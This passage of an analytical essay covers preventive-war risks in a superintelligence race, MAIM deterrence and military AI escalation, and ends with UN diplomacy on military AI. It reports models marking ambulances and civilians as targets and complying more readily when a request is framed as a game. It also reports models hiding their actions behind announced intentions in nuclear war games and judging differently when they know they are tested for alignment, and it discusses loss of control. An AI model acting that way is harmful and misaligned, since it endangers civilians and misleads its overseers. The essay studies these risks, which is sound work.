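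However, that calculation assumes A gets everything B would be willing to concede. If A bargains less well, a much smaller suspicion is enough.

| What A gets in the later bargain | With the shift | Without the shift | A attacks if its probability of a shift is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most B would concede | 0.4 | 0.7 | 67% |
| Halfway between the two limits | 0.3 | 0.6 | 33% |
| The least A would accept | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0% |

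The example also assumes that war would stop the shift permanently, that A cares only about the average outcome, and that A must decide now. All three assumptions are doubtful for AI. Bombing data centres might only delay a programme, which makes war less attractive. A could usually wait a year and reassess, unless it feared an advance so fast that the warning would come too late. Brundage thinks the point of no return could come within weeks or months, or that governments could believe it would. Uncertainty about speed can therefore give A a reason to attack instead of waiting.

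The damage from war matters just as much. If war does 0.15 in damage to each side instead of 0.1, A gains nothing by attacking even when the shift is certain. Suppose both sides think a war would probably do 0.1 in damage to each of them, but see a 10% chance that it would go nuclear and do 0.8 instead. The average damage is then 0.17 each, or 0.34 together, which is more than the 0.3 drop in A's chance of winning. A small risk of nuclear war is therefore enough to keep the peace between these two states, provided they take it seriously.

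Uncertainty about the other side's costs can lead to war in a different way, because a state may understate its costs to get a better deal. Suppose war would cost B 0.25. B would later concede up to 0.55, so A would have a reason to wait. But if B pretends that war would cost it only 0.1, A will expect B to concede no more than 0.4 and will attack.

Researchers disagree about how likely such conflict is. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, provides a framework of the variables that shape the risk, and other researchers place the two among those who consider preventive war least likely. Rendall and colleagues also give reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over computer research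 that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and clear evidence that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself might look just as threatening. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China.

### Whether a leading state can reassure its rivals

If the danger is that rivals don't believe the leading state's promises, that state could look for promises it would suffer for breaking. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States might convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and find that most of the usual methods work badly.

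A public pledge is credible because breaking it would damage the country's reputation, but a state with overwhelming power might not care, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Spending money to show good faith does not help either, because an aggressive government would spend just as much to avoid an attack while it finishes its AI. Intentions can also change when a new president takes office or when power makes a government more ambitious.

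A deposit that the leader would forfeit looks more promising. The United States could keep many AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its commitments. The amount would be hard to set, because a sum that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure whether overwhelming superiority is possible, whether the United States will get it, or whether Washington would abuse it. In the example above, partial reassurance would be enough to prevent war if A expected the best later bargain. B would only have to convince A that the probability of a harmful shift was 60% rather than 70%.

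Reassurance would also have to cover companies. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a sign of American state power. A company's breakthrough could therefore alarm Beijing even if the US government had no plans to use it.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) assume that rivals will respond to a state's bid for AI dominance. They describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states deter any such bid by threatening to sabotage it. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, states threaten to disable a dangerous project before anyone can finish it, rather than to retaliate after an attack.

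A state might begin its sabotage by spying on a project and covertly damaging it, then move to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. In the earlier example, A would prevent the shift in power without fighting a war. For this to work, states must be able to detect a dangerous project, agree roughly on what counts as one, and stop it without provoking much retaliation.

Arnold's main criticism concerns detection. A false alarm could start a conflict if, for example, the United States saw China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistook this for a push towards superintelligence. Failing to detect a real push could let a rival win. Chips and data centres are the easiest to watch, but R1 showed that algorithms can matter as much. Research is also spread over many laboratories, and the spying needed to watch them could raise tensions, since a spy who can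 monitor a project can probably steal from it. Arnold fears that each side will attack early because it expects the other to do the same.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want states to add inspections and other forms of transparency over time. Their reply answers only part of the objection. Rivals would misread each other without MAIM too, but a policy of attacking suspicious projects makes each mistake more dangerous.

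The proposed threshold is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis argues that such red lines are unclear and hard to monitor. A recursion might also take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections are that it would take months to years. They add that a threat need not be precise. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has brought down the US power grid.

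The automation of AI research may be harder to see than an attack on a power grid. AI coding agents already do a great deal of the work at AI companies, and a laboratory could hand over the rest gradually. There might be no particular day on which a foreign spy could report that people had stopped doing the research.

Whether sabotage would work depends partly on engineering. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier AI projects (those building the most capable models) are easy targets. Their data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, most companies have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Protecting all this would take time and money that a company needs for the race. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that these projects may not stay easy targets. They argue that if projects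 become resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, missiles will be the only threat left, and the arrangement will become dangerously unstable.

The threat may also fail to deter. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND point out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose rivals destroy its project. If sabotage succeeds 80% of the time, a state that carries on still has a 20% chance of keeping its project. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state would have to spend heavily on protection and that, if it also refused to negotiate, it would reveal hostile intentions and justify "sober next steps". It is hard to see what those steps would be, apart from the kind of war that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

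Past sabotage gives limited reassurance that sabotaging a rival's AI projects would not provoke retaliation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. The United States was far stronger than Iran and North Korea, and the Allies were already at war with Germany. None of these cases shows how China or the United States would react to an attack on data centres worth billions of dollars.

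Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states reduce the danger by explaining their escalation steps in advance and building data centres away from cities. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect a norm to develop in which governments see a bid for superintelligence as an act of war and sabotage as self-defence. That may happen, but the threat of sabotage has to be tolerable before the norm exists. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

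Abecassis accepts the premise that states will not watch passively as a rival approaches superintelligence. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is more convincing as a description of the pressure to act than as a system a government could rely on.

### Racing and the case for a secure lead

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. The usual reason for racing is that the winner would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. If that is true, rivals who see a state racing have a strong reason to attack before it finishes. Rushing also makes the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, and a government that does keep control could use it against its own citizens. They conclude that states should cooperate to avoid building superintelligence.

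Rendall and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about what they call the "triple risk". A state that joins the race could lose it, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI it builds. The risk of losing is the weakest of these three reasons not to race, because a state that holds back can also fall behind. It is a stronger reason if China is not yet racing, because an American sprint could then prompt China to start.

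Loss of control is the risk with no real precedent in earlier arms races. In the 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though they did not necessarily expect it to succeed in taking power. This risk also limits how much promises of restraint can reassure other states. A state that fully trusted American intentions might still want to sabotage an American project if it thought the AI could escape, and Hendrycks and Khoja think even allies would be alarmed.

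The second and third risks interact awkwardly. Leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a war over it, but also less likely to pay for precautions. Convincing them that the danger is real could improve safety but also make a preventive attack more tempting. Rendall and colleagues favour sharing safety research, partly because it avoids this problem, since no country gains if its rival loses control of its AI. Similarly, during the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons.

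Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued instead that a secure American lead would be safer. He wanted a lead partly to buy time for safety work, but he also thought superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, so it mattered which country got it first. With that lead, Washington could set up an international safety regime and bring China into it. On this view, a close race is the worst case because neither side can risk slowing down and neither can impose rules on the other.

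The bargaining example gives this argument some support. A is tempted to attack only while it still has a good chance of winning. Once the shift is complete, A gains more by accepting B's settlement than by fighting, so the danger lies in the transition. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would not launch a preventive war during that period, and that the United States could afterwards intimidate or disarm it without unacceptable losses. The plan also requires a government that would use its lead for safety work. Hendrycks and colleagues, who share Aschenbrenner's view of how powerful superintelligence would be, reject an attempt at monopoly because they expect rivals to sabotage it.

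The risk of conflict depends heavily on whether Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still deter a state with superintelligence. If he is, China could tolerate an American lead, but Washington could not use that lead to dictate terms. If he is wrong, Washington might be able to dictate terms, but China would have a much stronger reason to act first. Supporters of a secure lead have not shown that it could be large enough for Washington to impose a safety regime without seeming large enough to China to justify a war.

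Some RAND researchers want to reduce the advantage of leading in AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, think the belief in an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage causes much of the danger. They propose making the systems and industries on which AI depends more resilient, so that attacking them would achieve less. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience conflicts directly with MAIM, which depends on data centres remaining vulnerable. A hardened American data centre would be a poor target for a preventive attack, but Chinese planners who were relying on sabotage might see its construction as a reason to attack sooner.

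## How military AI can escalate a crisis

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone intends it. Armed forces can escalate a conflict by mistake if they trust their machines too much or too little. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Crews of Patriot air-defence batteries made the opposite mistake in 2003, trusting the machine too much. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents that killed three people after an automated aid made an error and established practice favoured the automatic settings.

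Targeting involves more software than it used to, but the steps are similar. A sensor detects something, software classifies it and recommends a response, an officer approves a strike, and the other side has to work out what the strike meant. AI can introduce or catch errors at any of these steps.

### Less time to decide

Armed forces want AI in large part for speed. Before 2026, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran. That is one every 86 seconds on average, but the time spent on each target can't be inferred from this figure, because planners can prepare targets in advance and several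 teams can work at once.

In a crisis, leaders need time to find out that an alarm was false or to call the other side. A state that expects its rival to strike quickly has to decide sooner. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that many participants at a UN meeting in Geneva in June 2026 warned of unintended escalation for this reason.

The opposing argument is that faster analysis gives people more time to think. If a leader has 30 minutes to respond and software cuts the time needed to sort intelligence from 20 minutes to 5, the time left for judgment rises from 10 minutes to 25. This works only if commanders use the saved time to deliberate rather than to strike more targets. In Iran, they seem to have used it to strike more targets. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that officials told Bloomberg the Trump administration's order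 for an overwhelming air assault had shortened the time for finalising targets.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials initially reported at least 168 deaths. A UN-backed fact-finding mission later reported 157, and Bloomberg, in its account of the Pentagon's inquiry, put the number of children killed at 123.

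The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images found that it had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. US intelligence records still listed the site as military. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, reports that an analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not connect to the main targeting database.

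The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, so the public account of AI's role comes from officials who described the findings to Bloomberg. They blamed faulty intelligence, old imagery, the rushed schedule, cuts to civilian-protection staff, and heavy reliance on AI. They said some personnel at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting its deficiencies, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

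EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Even if it did, none of the published accounts establishes that software decided on its own to attack the school. Central Command's commander says humans keep the final authority over what to attack. The UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but that finding does not settle what AI contributed.

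Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame, because people had supplied the outdated data. They are probably right about where the error began, since a bad database entry could have led to the same strike in 2003. But if their account is accurate, AI still made the error harder to catch, because staff assumed the software checked something it was not built to check.

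Better software might also have prevented the strike. The walls, separate entrances and playground were visible in satellite images for years, and a program could compare every site on a target list with recent pictures. A source quoted by Bloomberg said that Palantir has built tools since the attack that check for reasons to disqualify a target.

Minab is evidence of targeting errors, but not direct evidence of escalation, because the war had already begun. In a standoff between nuclear-armed states, a similar mistake could give one of them a reason to start fighting.

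### When people trust machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies, as in the Patriot accidents. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine, as in the Vincennes incident.

Horowitz and Kahn tested how advice from AI and from human analysts affected the decisions of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own forces or to an enemy. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was right and whether the adviser had finished its testing and training.

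People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25% among people who knew a little more and fell to 16% among those with the most background. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But changing an answer was not always a mistake, because half the possible suggestions were correct. The estimate for people with the most background is also based on few participants, since only 25 answered both questions about AI correctly.

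In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked only at the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice themselves. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex. Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested, but this information barely affected the comparison group.

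The comparison suggests that training helps, although the two surveys took place three years apart and cadets may differ from other students in ways besides training. The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure looks inflated, since the total is close to the number of all easy rounds with AI advice and so appears to include rounds in which the participant was already right and had nothing to change.

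The experiment tested whether people follow a wrong suggestion, but not whether they stop looking for problems when the system raises no alarm. This gap is more important for understanding Minab, because officials described the second kind of error at Central Command.

More accurate AI could make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review finding that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose a system is wrong in 10% of cases and officers catch 80% of its errors, so errors get through in 2% of cases. If an improved system were wrong in only 4% of cases but officers relaxed and caught only half of its errors, the same 2% would get through. The improvement would still help if officers caught more than half.

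### Unfamiliar conditions and deception

Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, according to Pentagon data cited by Military Times. That average can hide large differences between places. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of language models on military decisions, found that the models did best in open or desert terrain and in conventional wars between states, probably because their training text covers such wars most thoroughly. They did substantially worse in cities. In 71 scenarios where one side was far stronger, the models often abandoned military doctrine altogether.

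Model size also affected decision quality. The leading commercial models scored above 0.65 even in highly complex scenarios, while small models meant to run on devices in the field scored below 0.25 in all but the simplest. A unit that loses its connection to a data centre might have to rely on a small model.

An enemy can create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. Ihor Matviyuk runs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones and uses them at the front. He told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half the targets because they are all camouflaged. This is one manufacturer's estimate, but he has little reason to understate what such drones can do. Persi Paoli and colleagues add that attackers can exploit weaknesses in the AI system itself.

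Combining sensors offers some protection against decoys, because one that looks like a missile launcher on camera may not look like one on radar. But an opponent that learns how the software weighs data from each sensor can design a decoy that works on all of them. In a crisis, a false target is usually more dangerous than a missed one, because it could convince a commander that an attack is coming.

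### Tests of models that pick targets

In November 2026, the evaluation company Vals AI published a test of whether general-purpose models would pick out military targets. The test covered 14 models, according to CNews' *ИИ-модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google при тестировании наводили дроны на скорую* (2026). In one scenario, the models had to draw boxes around military targets in realistic computer-generated drone footage. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71% of responses, and that in some images it marked ambulances, medical staff and civilians. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra marked at least one target in only 6% of responses, but in 92% when the researchers said the exercise was a game.

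These percentages mostly measure willingness, since a box around a tank counts as much as a box around an ambulance. To measure a specific error, another scenario used real satellite photographs of Minab. Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target in 69% of responses. OpenAI's models never marked it on a plain request, but they usually refused such requests or returned an empty list, so this does not show that they recognised a school. With the game story, they marked it in up to 41% of cases.

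In a third scenario, the models reported whether people were visible in an image and were then shown the same place after an air strike. Most models kept reporting after they were shown images of the dead. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra stopped after a few rounds, unless the researchers had described the scenario as a game.

In NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, an Anthropic spokesperson said that the test assessed image recognition rather than a real military operation, and that such uses break the company's rules. Vals also tested commercial models, not the versions that companies supply to armed forces. The Minab result would be more informative if compared with the error rate of human analysts who had only the same photographs.

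Changes between model versions may matter more to an army than any single score. Anthropic's Opus 4.5, the previous year's version, marked targets on satellite images in 6% of responses, while Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44% to 13%. An army that updates its model without retesting it could end up with a system that behaves very differently from the one it approved.

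### One mistake repeated many times

Israeli forces in Gaza have used two decision-support systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. Early reports said operators had only seconds to decide on a strike Lavender suggested. Kahn and colleagues, relying on later reporting, think that this was probably wrong and that the way Israel used Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept.

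If so, much of the responsibility lies with whoever sets the threshold. Suppose commanders accept anyone whom the system rates as 90% likely to be a combatant, and that these ratings are accurate. They should expect one mistake in a list of 10 names and 100 in a list of 1,000, even though the standard has not changed. If the system is overconfident that certain kinds of people, such as police officers or relatives of fighters, are combatants, it will repeat that mistake throughout the list.

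Human analysts also make mistakes, but different analysts tend to make different ones, and a colleague may notice them. Software has other advantages. Persi Paoli and colleagues point out that it could include legal checks on targeting, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate. A commander can also correct software everywhere at once. Raising the threshold to 99% would cut the expected mistakes among 1,000 names from 100 to 10. But someone must first discover the error, and a fast campaign may not allow enough time for that.

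Repetition can also change how an opponent interprets a mistake. A government may accept that one strike on an ambulance was an accident, but if ten are hit in a day, it will probably conclude that its enemy is targeting them deliberately.

### When two systems react to each other

Suppose two rivals use software to respond to each other's military moves. If each response is 20% more intense than the move the software detects, the tenth response will be about six times as intense as the first move. If each response is 20% less intense, the tenth will be only about a tenth as intense as the first move, and the incident will fade away.

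Faster responses leave officials less time to stop this spiral, though speed does not create it. In a sequence of ten responses, officials have over a week to notice the spiral and call the other side on a hotline if each response takes a day, but only ten minutes if each takes a minute.

Software doesn't panic or want revenge, so automation could make a crisis safer if both governments set their systems to respond with less force than they detect. But the systems respond to what their sensors report, so a system set to respond with 0.8 times the force it detects will respond with 1.2 times the actual force if it overestimates every move by 50%.

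No well-documented crisis has escalated this way, so most of the evidence comes from simulations. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the most detailed of these, had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5–15% risk of an accident that made them more severe, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

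At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. The models never used any of the eight concessions available to them, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. It was mostly restrained in its four open-ended games against other models and lost them all, but it won six of eight games with a time limit. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, compared with 17% of those without one. Near the end of one game, it chose a nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident rule turned this into all-out nuclear war. Models reached that level three times, twice by accident and once through a deliberate choice by Gemini.

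The rules of the game probably explain some of this. On each turn, the side that acted more aggressively gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The models' instructions also included lines such as a warning that the opportunity might not come again. Payne ran only 21 games and had no human players under the same rules for comparison. He also notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to isolate. Still, GPT-5.2 looked safe when it had no deadline, which is a good reason to test a model under time pressure before relying on its advice.

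### What war games show about real commanders

An older experiment, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), recruited 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams. In the game, the teams advised a US president during a crisis between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models, all now obsolete, simulated teams playing the same game.

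GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9, so the newer models were less like them. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed with each other, and describing them all as pacifists or all as "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change what they did. When GPT-3.5 received the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation with China, it fired on Chinese vessels more often.

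In simulations from early 2024, described in Vice's *AI Launches Nukes In ‘Worrying’ War Simulation*, five models also all tended to escalate. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and all three models selected some civilian targets. The average civilian harm they accepted per strike rose from 16.5 early in a simulation to 27.7 late in it, on a scale of simulated casualties. These models are too old to tell us much about current ones, but a test of a single decision would have missed the increase in accepted harm.

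Newer tests raise doubts about how well such results apply to real use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) found that models' answers varied between identical runs and depended on the framing of the scenario and the order of the options. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) collected 12,800 judgments from 20 models on whether to launch a war, and found that the judgments changed when the models were tested for alignment. A model that seems cautious in a safety test might therefore give different advice in a military headquarters.

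Simulations are useful for finding conditions under which a model gives dangerous advice, since researchers can run thousands of them cheaply. They are much weaker evidence of how commanders would behave, because commanders fear for their own country, answer to superiors and can ignore the software. Human war games are artificial too, because nobody dies if the players get it wrong. In the most informative experiment, experienced officers would face the same crisis with and without a current model's advice, and researchers would measure how often the advice made their decisions worse. The West Point study comes closest, but its participants were students, and their task was to identify aircraft rather than decide whether to retaliate.

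## Military AI at the United Nations

On 30 October 2026, the First Committee adopted a resolution on military AI with 171 states in favour. Nguyen (2026), in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, reports that the resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. Until then, the UN had held only one dedicated meeting on the subject for all member states, which lasted three days. But a dialogue is still far from rules, and the United States and Russia had both voted against a milder text the year before.

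### How a subject gets onto the UN agenda

The UN usually takes up a new security problem in small steps. A few states write a draft resolution and collect co-sponsors. If it passes, the secretary-general asks governments for their views and publishes a report. States meet to discuss the report, then decide in the next resolution whether to keep meeting and in what kind of body. One option is an open-ended working group, which any member state may join for discussion or negotiation.

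Sponsors of resolutions tend to ask for only a little more each year, so that governments that voted for the last text have no obvious reason to reject the new one. This method is slow. The General Assembly set up its first open-ended working group on cyber security in 2018, and states did not agree on a permanent forum until 2025.

The Netherlands and South Korea proposed the first UN draft resolution on military AI in autumn 2024. The Dutch government wanted states to discuss who is responsible when AI makes a mistake and how to prevent a new arms race, according to its *United Nations adopts Dutch AI resolution* (2024). The First Committee adopted the draft by 165 votes to 2 (Russia and North Korea), with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

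The full UN General Assembly adopted *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024) as resolution 79/239 on 24 December 2024. Its opening lines affirm that international law applies throughout the life cycle of AI systems. Few governments dispute this, but it matters because it covers a system's design and testing as well as its use in battle. The resolution does not settle what the law requires of a programmer or a test engineer.

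The Assembly also asked the secretary-general to collect states' views and catalogue proposed rules, with a focus on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. States were already discussing those weapons under the CCW, the treaty on excessively harmful or indiscriminate weapons. This split avoided a dispute over which forum should handle them. It also meant that the new process covered the uses that outsiders find hardest to observe, such as intelligence analysis and decision support.

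The secretary-general's 2025 report, A/80/78, was the first on military AI. It drew on 49 submissions, 31 of them from states. Those states make up 16% of the UN's membership, so the report is a better guide to the views of interested governments than to world opinion.

The Dutch delegate introduced the second text in November 2025, telling the First Committee that the discussion had only grown more relevant, according to a United Nations transcript. The text had 63 co-sponsors by then. The committee adopted it by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, and the Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/58 on 1 December by 167 to 5, again with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel and the United States had joined Russia and North Korea in voting against, while Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained, according to the United Nations.

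Its main practical result was a three-day meeting in Geneva. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, had to organise the meeting and send the First Committee a "factual summary" of it. If states had to agree on a report, any of them could hold out for changes, whereas officials can write a factual summary without anyone's approval, though it commits nobody to anything.

The meeting, held on 15–17 June 2026, was the first of its kind under UN auspices, as Klare notes. The General Assembly had mandated it, whereas individual governments or outside organisations had started all earlier discussions of military AI, a difference that Small Wars Journal (2026) stressed beforehand. Non-governmental organisations also attended, but the United States did not.

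### What the 2026 resolution changes

The committee gave the new text 171 votes in October 2026, eight more than the previous text received. American opposition had therefore not begun to turn other states away from the process, even though the new text went further.

"Structured dialogue" has no fixed meaning in UN procedure. The phrase suggests a process more regular than the June meeting but weaker than a working group with a mandate to produce recommendations. Diplomats often choose such terms because they let supporters see the start of a standing body where doubters see only more talk. How much the dialogue achieves will depend on practical details such as how many days it gets, who chairs it and whether it has to produce a document.

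The Assembly's plenary, which has the final vote, was working through the First Committee's texts in the first days of December. It adopted an Algerian text on Mediterranean security on Thursday 3 December, according to Echorouk Online's *UN General Assembly Overwhelmingly Adopts Algeria’s Mediterranean Security Resolution*, and Chinese state media reported the next day that a Chinese text had passed. It is unclear from either report whether the plenary has voted on military AI. The plenary is very unlikely to reject the military AI text, since the same states vote in both bodies and the 2025 text gained four votes between committee and plenary.

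### Why the United States moved from yes to no

In 2024, the United States voted for the Dutch and South Korean text. The Biden administration was promoting its own voluntary declaration on military AI, which already encouraged most of what the resolution called for. In 2025, under President Trump, the United States voted against a text whose most concrete measure was a three-day meeting.

The administration's stated objection is to the UN's role. In the First Committee's debate in October 2026, the United States said the UN was not the right place to discuss "superintelligence in the military domain", according to PressAfrik, a Senegalese news site. A month earlier, it had told the Security Council that it opposed global governance of AI and warned against shifting responsibility to international organisations, CNews reported.

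Taken literally, this describes the Assembly's actions poorly. Resolution 80/58 does not govern anything, and it also covers systems such as targeting software and maintenance forecasts. An objection to debates on superintelligence would therefore not apply to most of the agenda, unless Washington now uses "superintelligence" to mean advanced AI in general.

The objection makes more sense as a worry about where the process could lead. Talks on autonomous weapons began as informal expert meetings, and most states now want them to end in binding rules. A government that expects the same to happen with military AI might prefer to stop the process at the first meeting, before other states have invested in it. The United States also has more to lose from limits than a country that is behind in AI. Trump told the UN in September 2026 that the United States was far ahead of China and everyone else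 in AI and intended to stay ahead.

But AI may explain less of the vote than it seems to, because in October 2026 the United States opposed two other texts in which no American technological lead was at stake. It cast the only vote against a resolution on illegal trade in small arms, which 178 states supported and which the First Committee had adopted without a vote every year from 2022 to 2025 (日本時事新聞, *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対*, 2026). It also joined Argentina and Israel in opposing a declaration on pandemics that 153 states supported (Global Issues, *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus*, 2026).

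If the United States objected to particular paragraphs, the sponsors could rewrite them. But if it objects to the UN taking on almost any new work, better wording is unlikely to help, and the sponsors would do better to keep the process useful until an American government wants to return.

The case for staying away also has a weakness on its own terms. In Geneva, the United States could have argued for testing standards that its own forces already aim to meet, or against definitions that would cover too much of its software. The meeting went ahead without it, leaving other governments to shape the discussion.

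### Why Russia prefers the Disarmament Commission

Russia has voted against both resolutions the Assembly has adopted on military AI. Its permanent representative to the UN has said that Russia sees no reason for additional limits on military AI. Russia still wants the UN to address the subject, and proposes that states discuss it in the Disarmament Commission.

The important difference between the commission and the other two forums, the First Committee and the Geneva exchanges, is the commission's consensus rule, which would let Russia block any recommendation. All three are open to every member state, so openness cannot explain Russia's preference for the commission.

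The commission's record suggests that it would move slowly. In November 2026, an Indian diplomat listed its three agreed texts on conventional arms, from 1993, 1999 and 2017, according to ETV Bharat's *India, Israel Vote Against UNGA Draft On Regional Conventional Arms Control* (2026). The diplomat, who was opposing a request to give the commission more such work, could see no reason for another round except to "keep the UN disarmament machinery busy". The dates are a matter of record, though India was defending its own interests in a dispute with Pakistan.

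Russia's conduct on other subjects suggests that it does not object in principle to new rules or majority votes. In October 2026, it tabled a First Committee draft on cyber security that favours a legally binding treaty built on national sovereignty, although it opposes similar committee action on military AI. States already had a permanent cyber forum, and Ukraine said that Russia could not control this forum from within and was trying to control it from outside. Russia called such accusations baseless and its text neutral.

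The simplest explanation for Russia's preference for the Disarmament Commission is that Russia already benefits from military AI, including AI-guided drones in its war with Ukraine, and would have to give something up under new limits. Discussion in the Commission would let it support the UN in principle with little risk that limits would result. Russia could reply that rules are worthless if major military powers reject them, and that consensus forces states to write rules those powers can accept. This is a serious argument, but it is weakened because Russia has not suggested any rule it could accept.

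### Why China votes yes

China voted for the military AI texts in 2024 and 2025, which fits its call at the Security Council for limits on AI.

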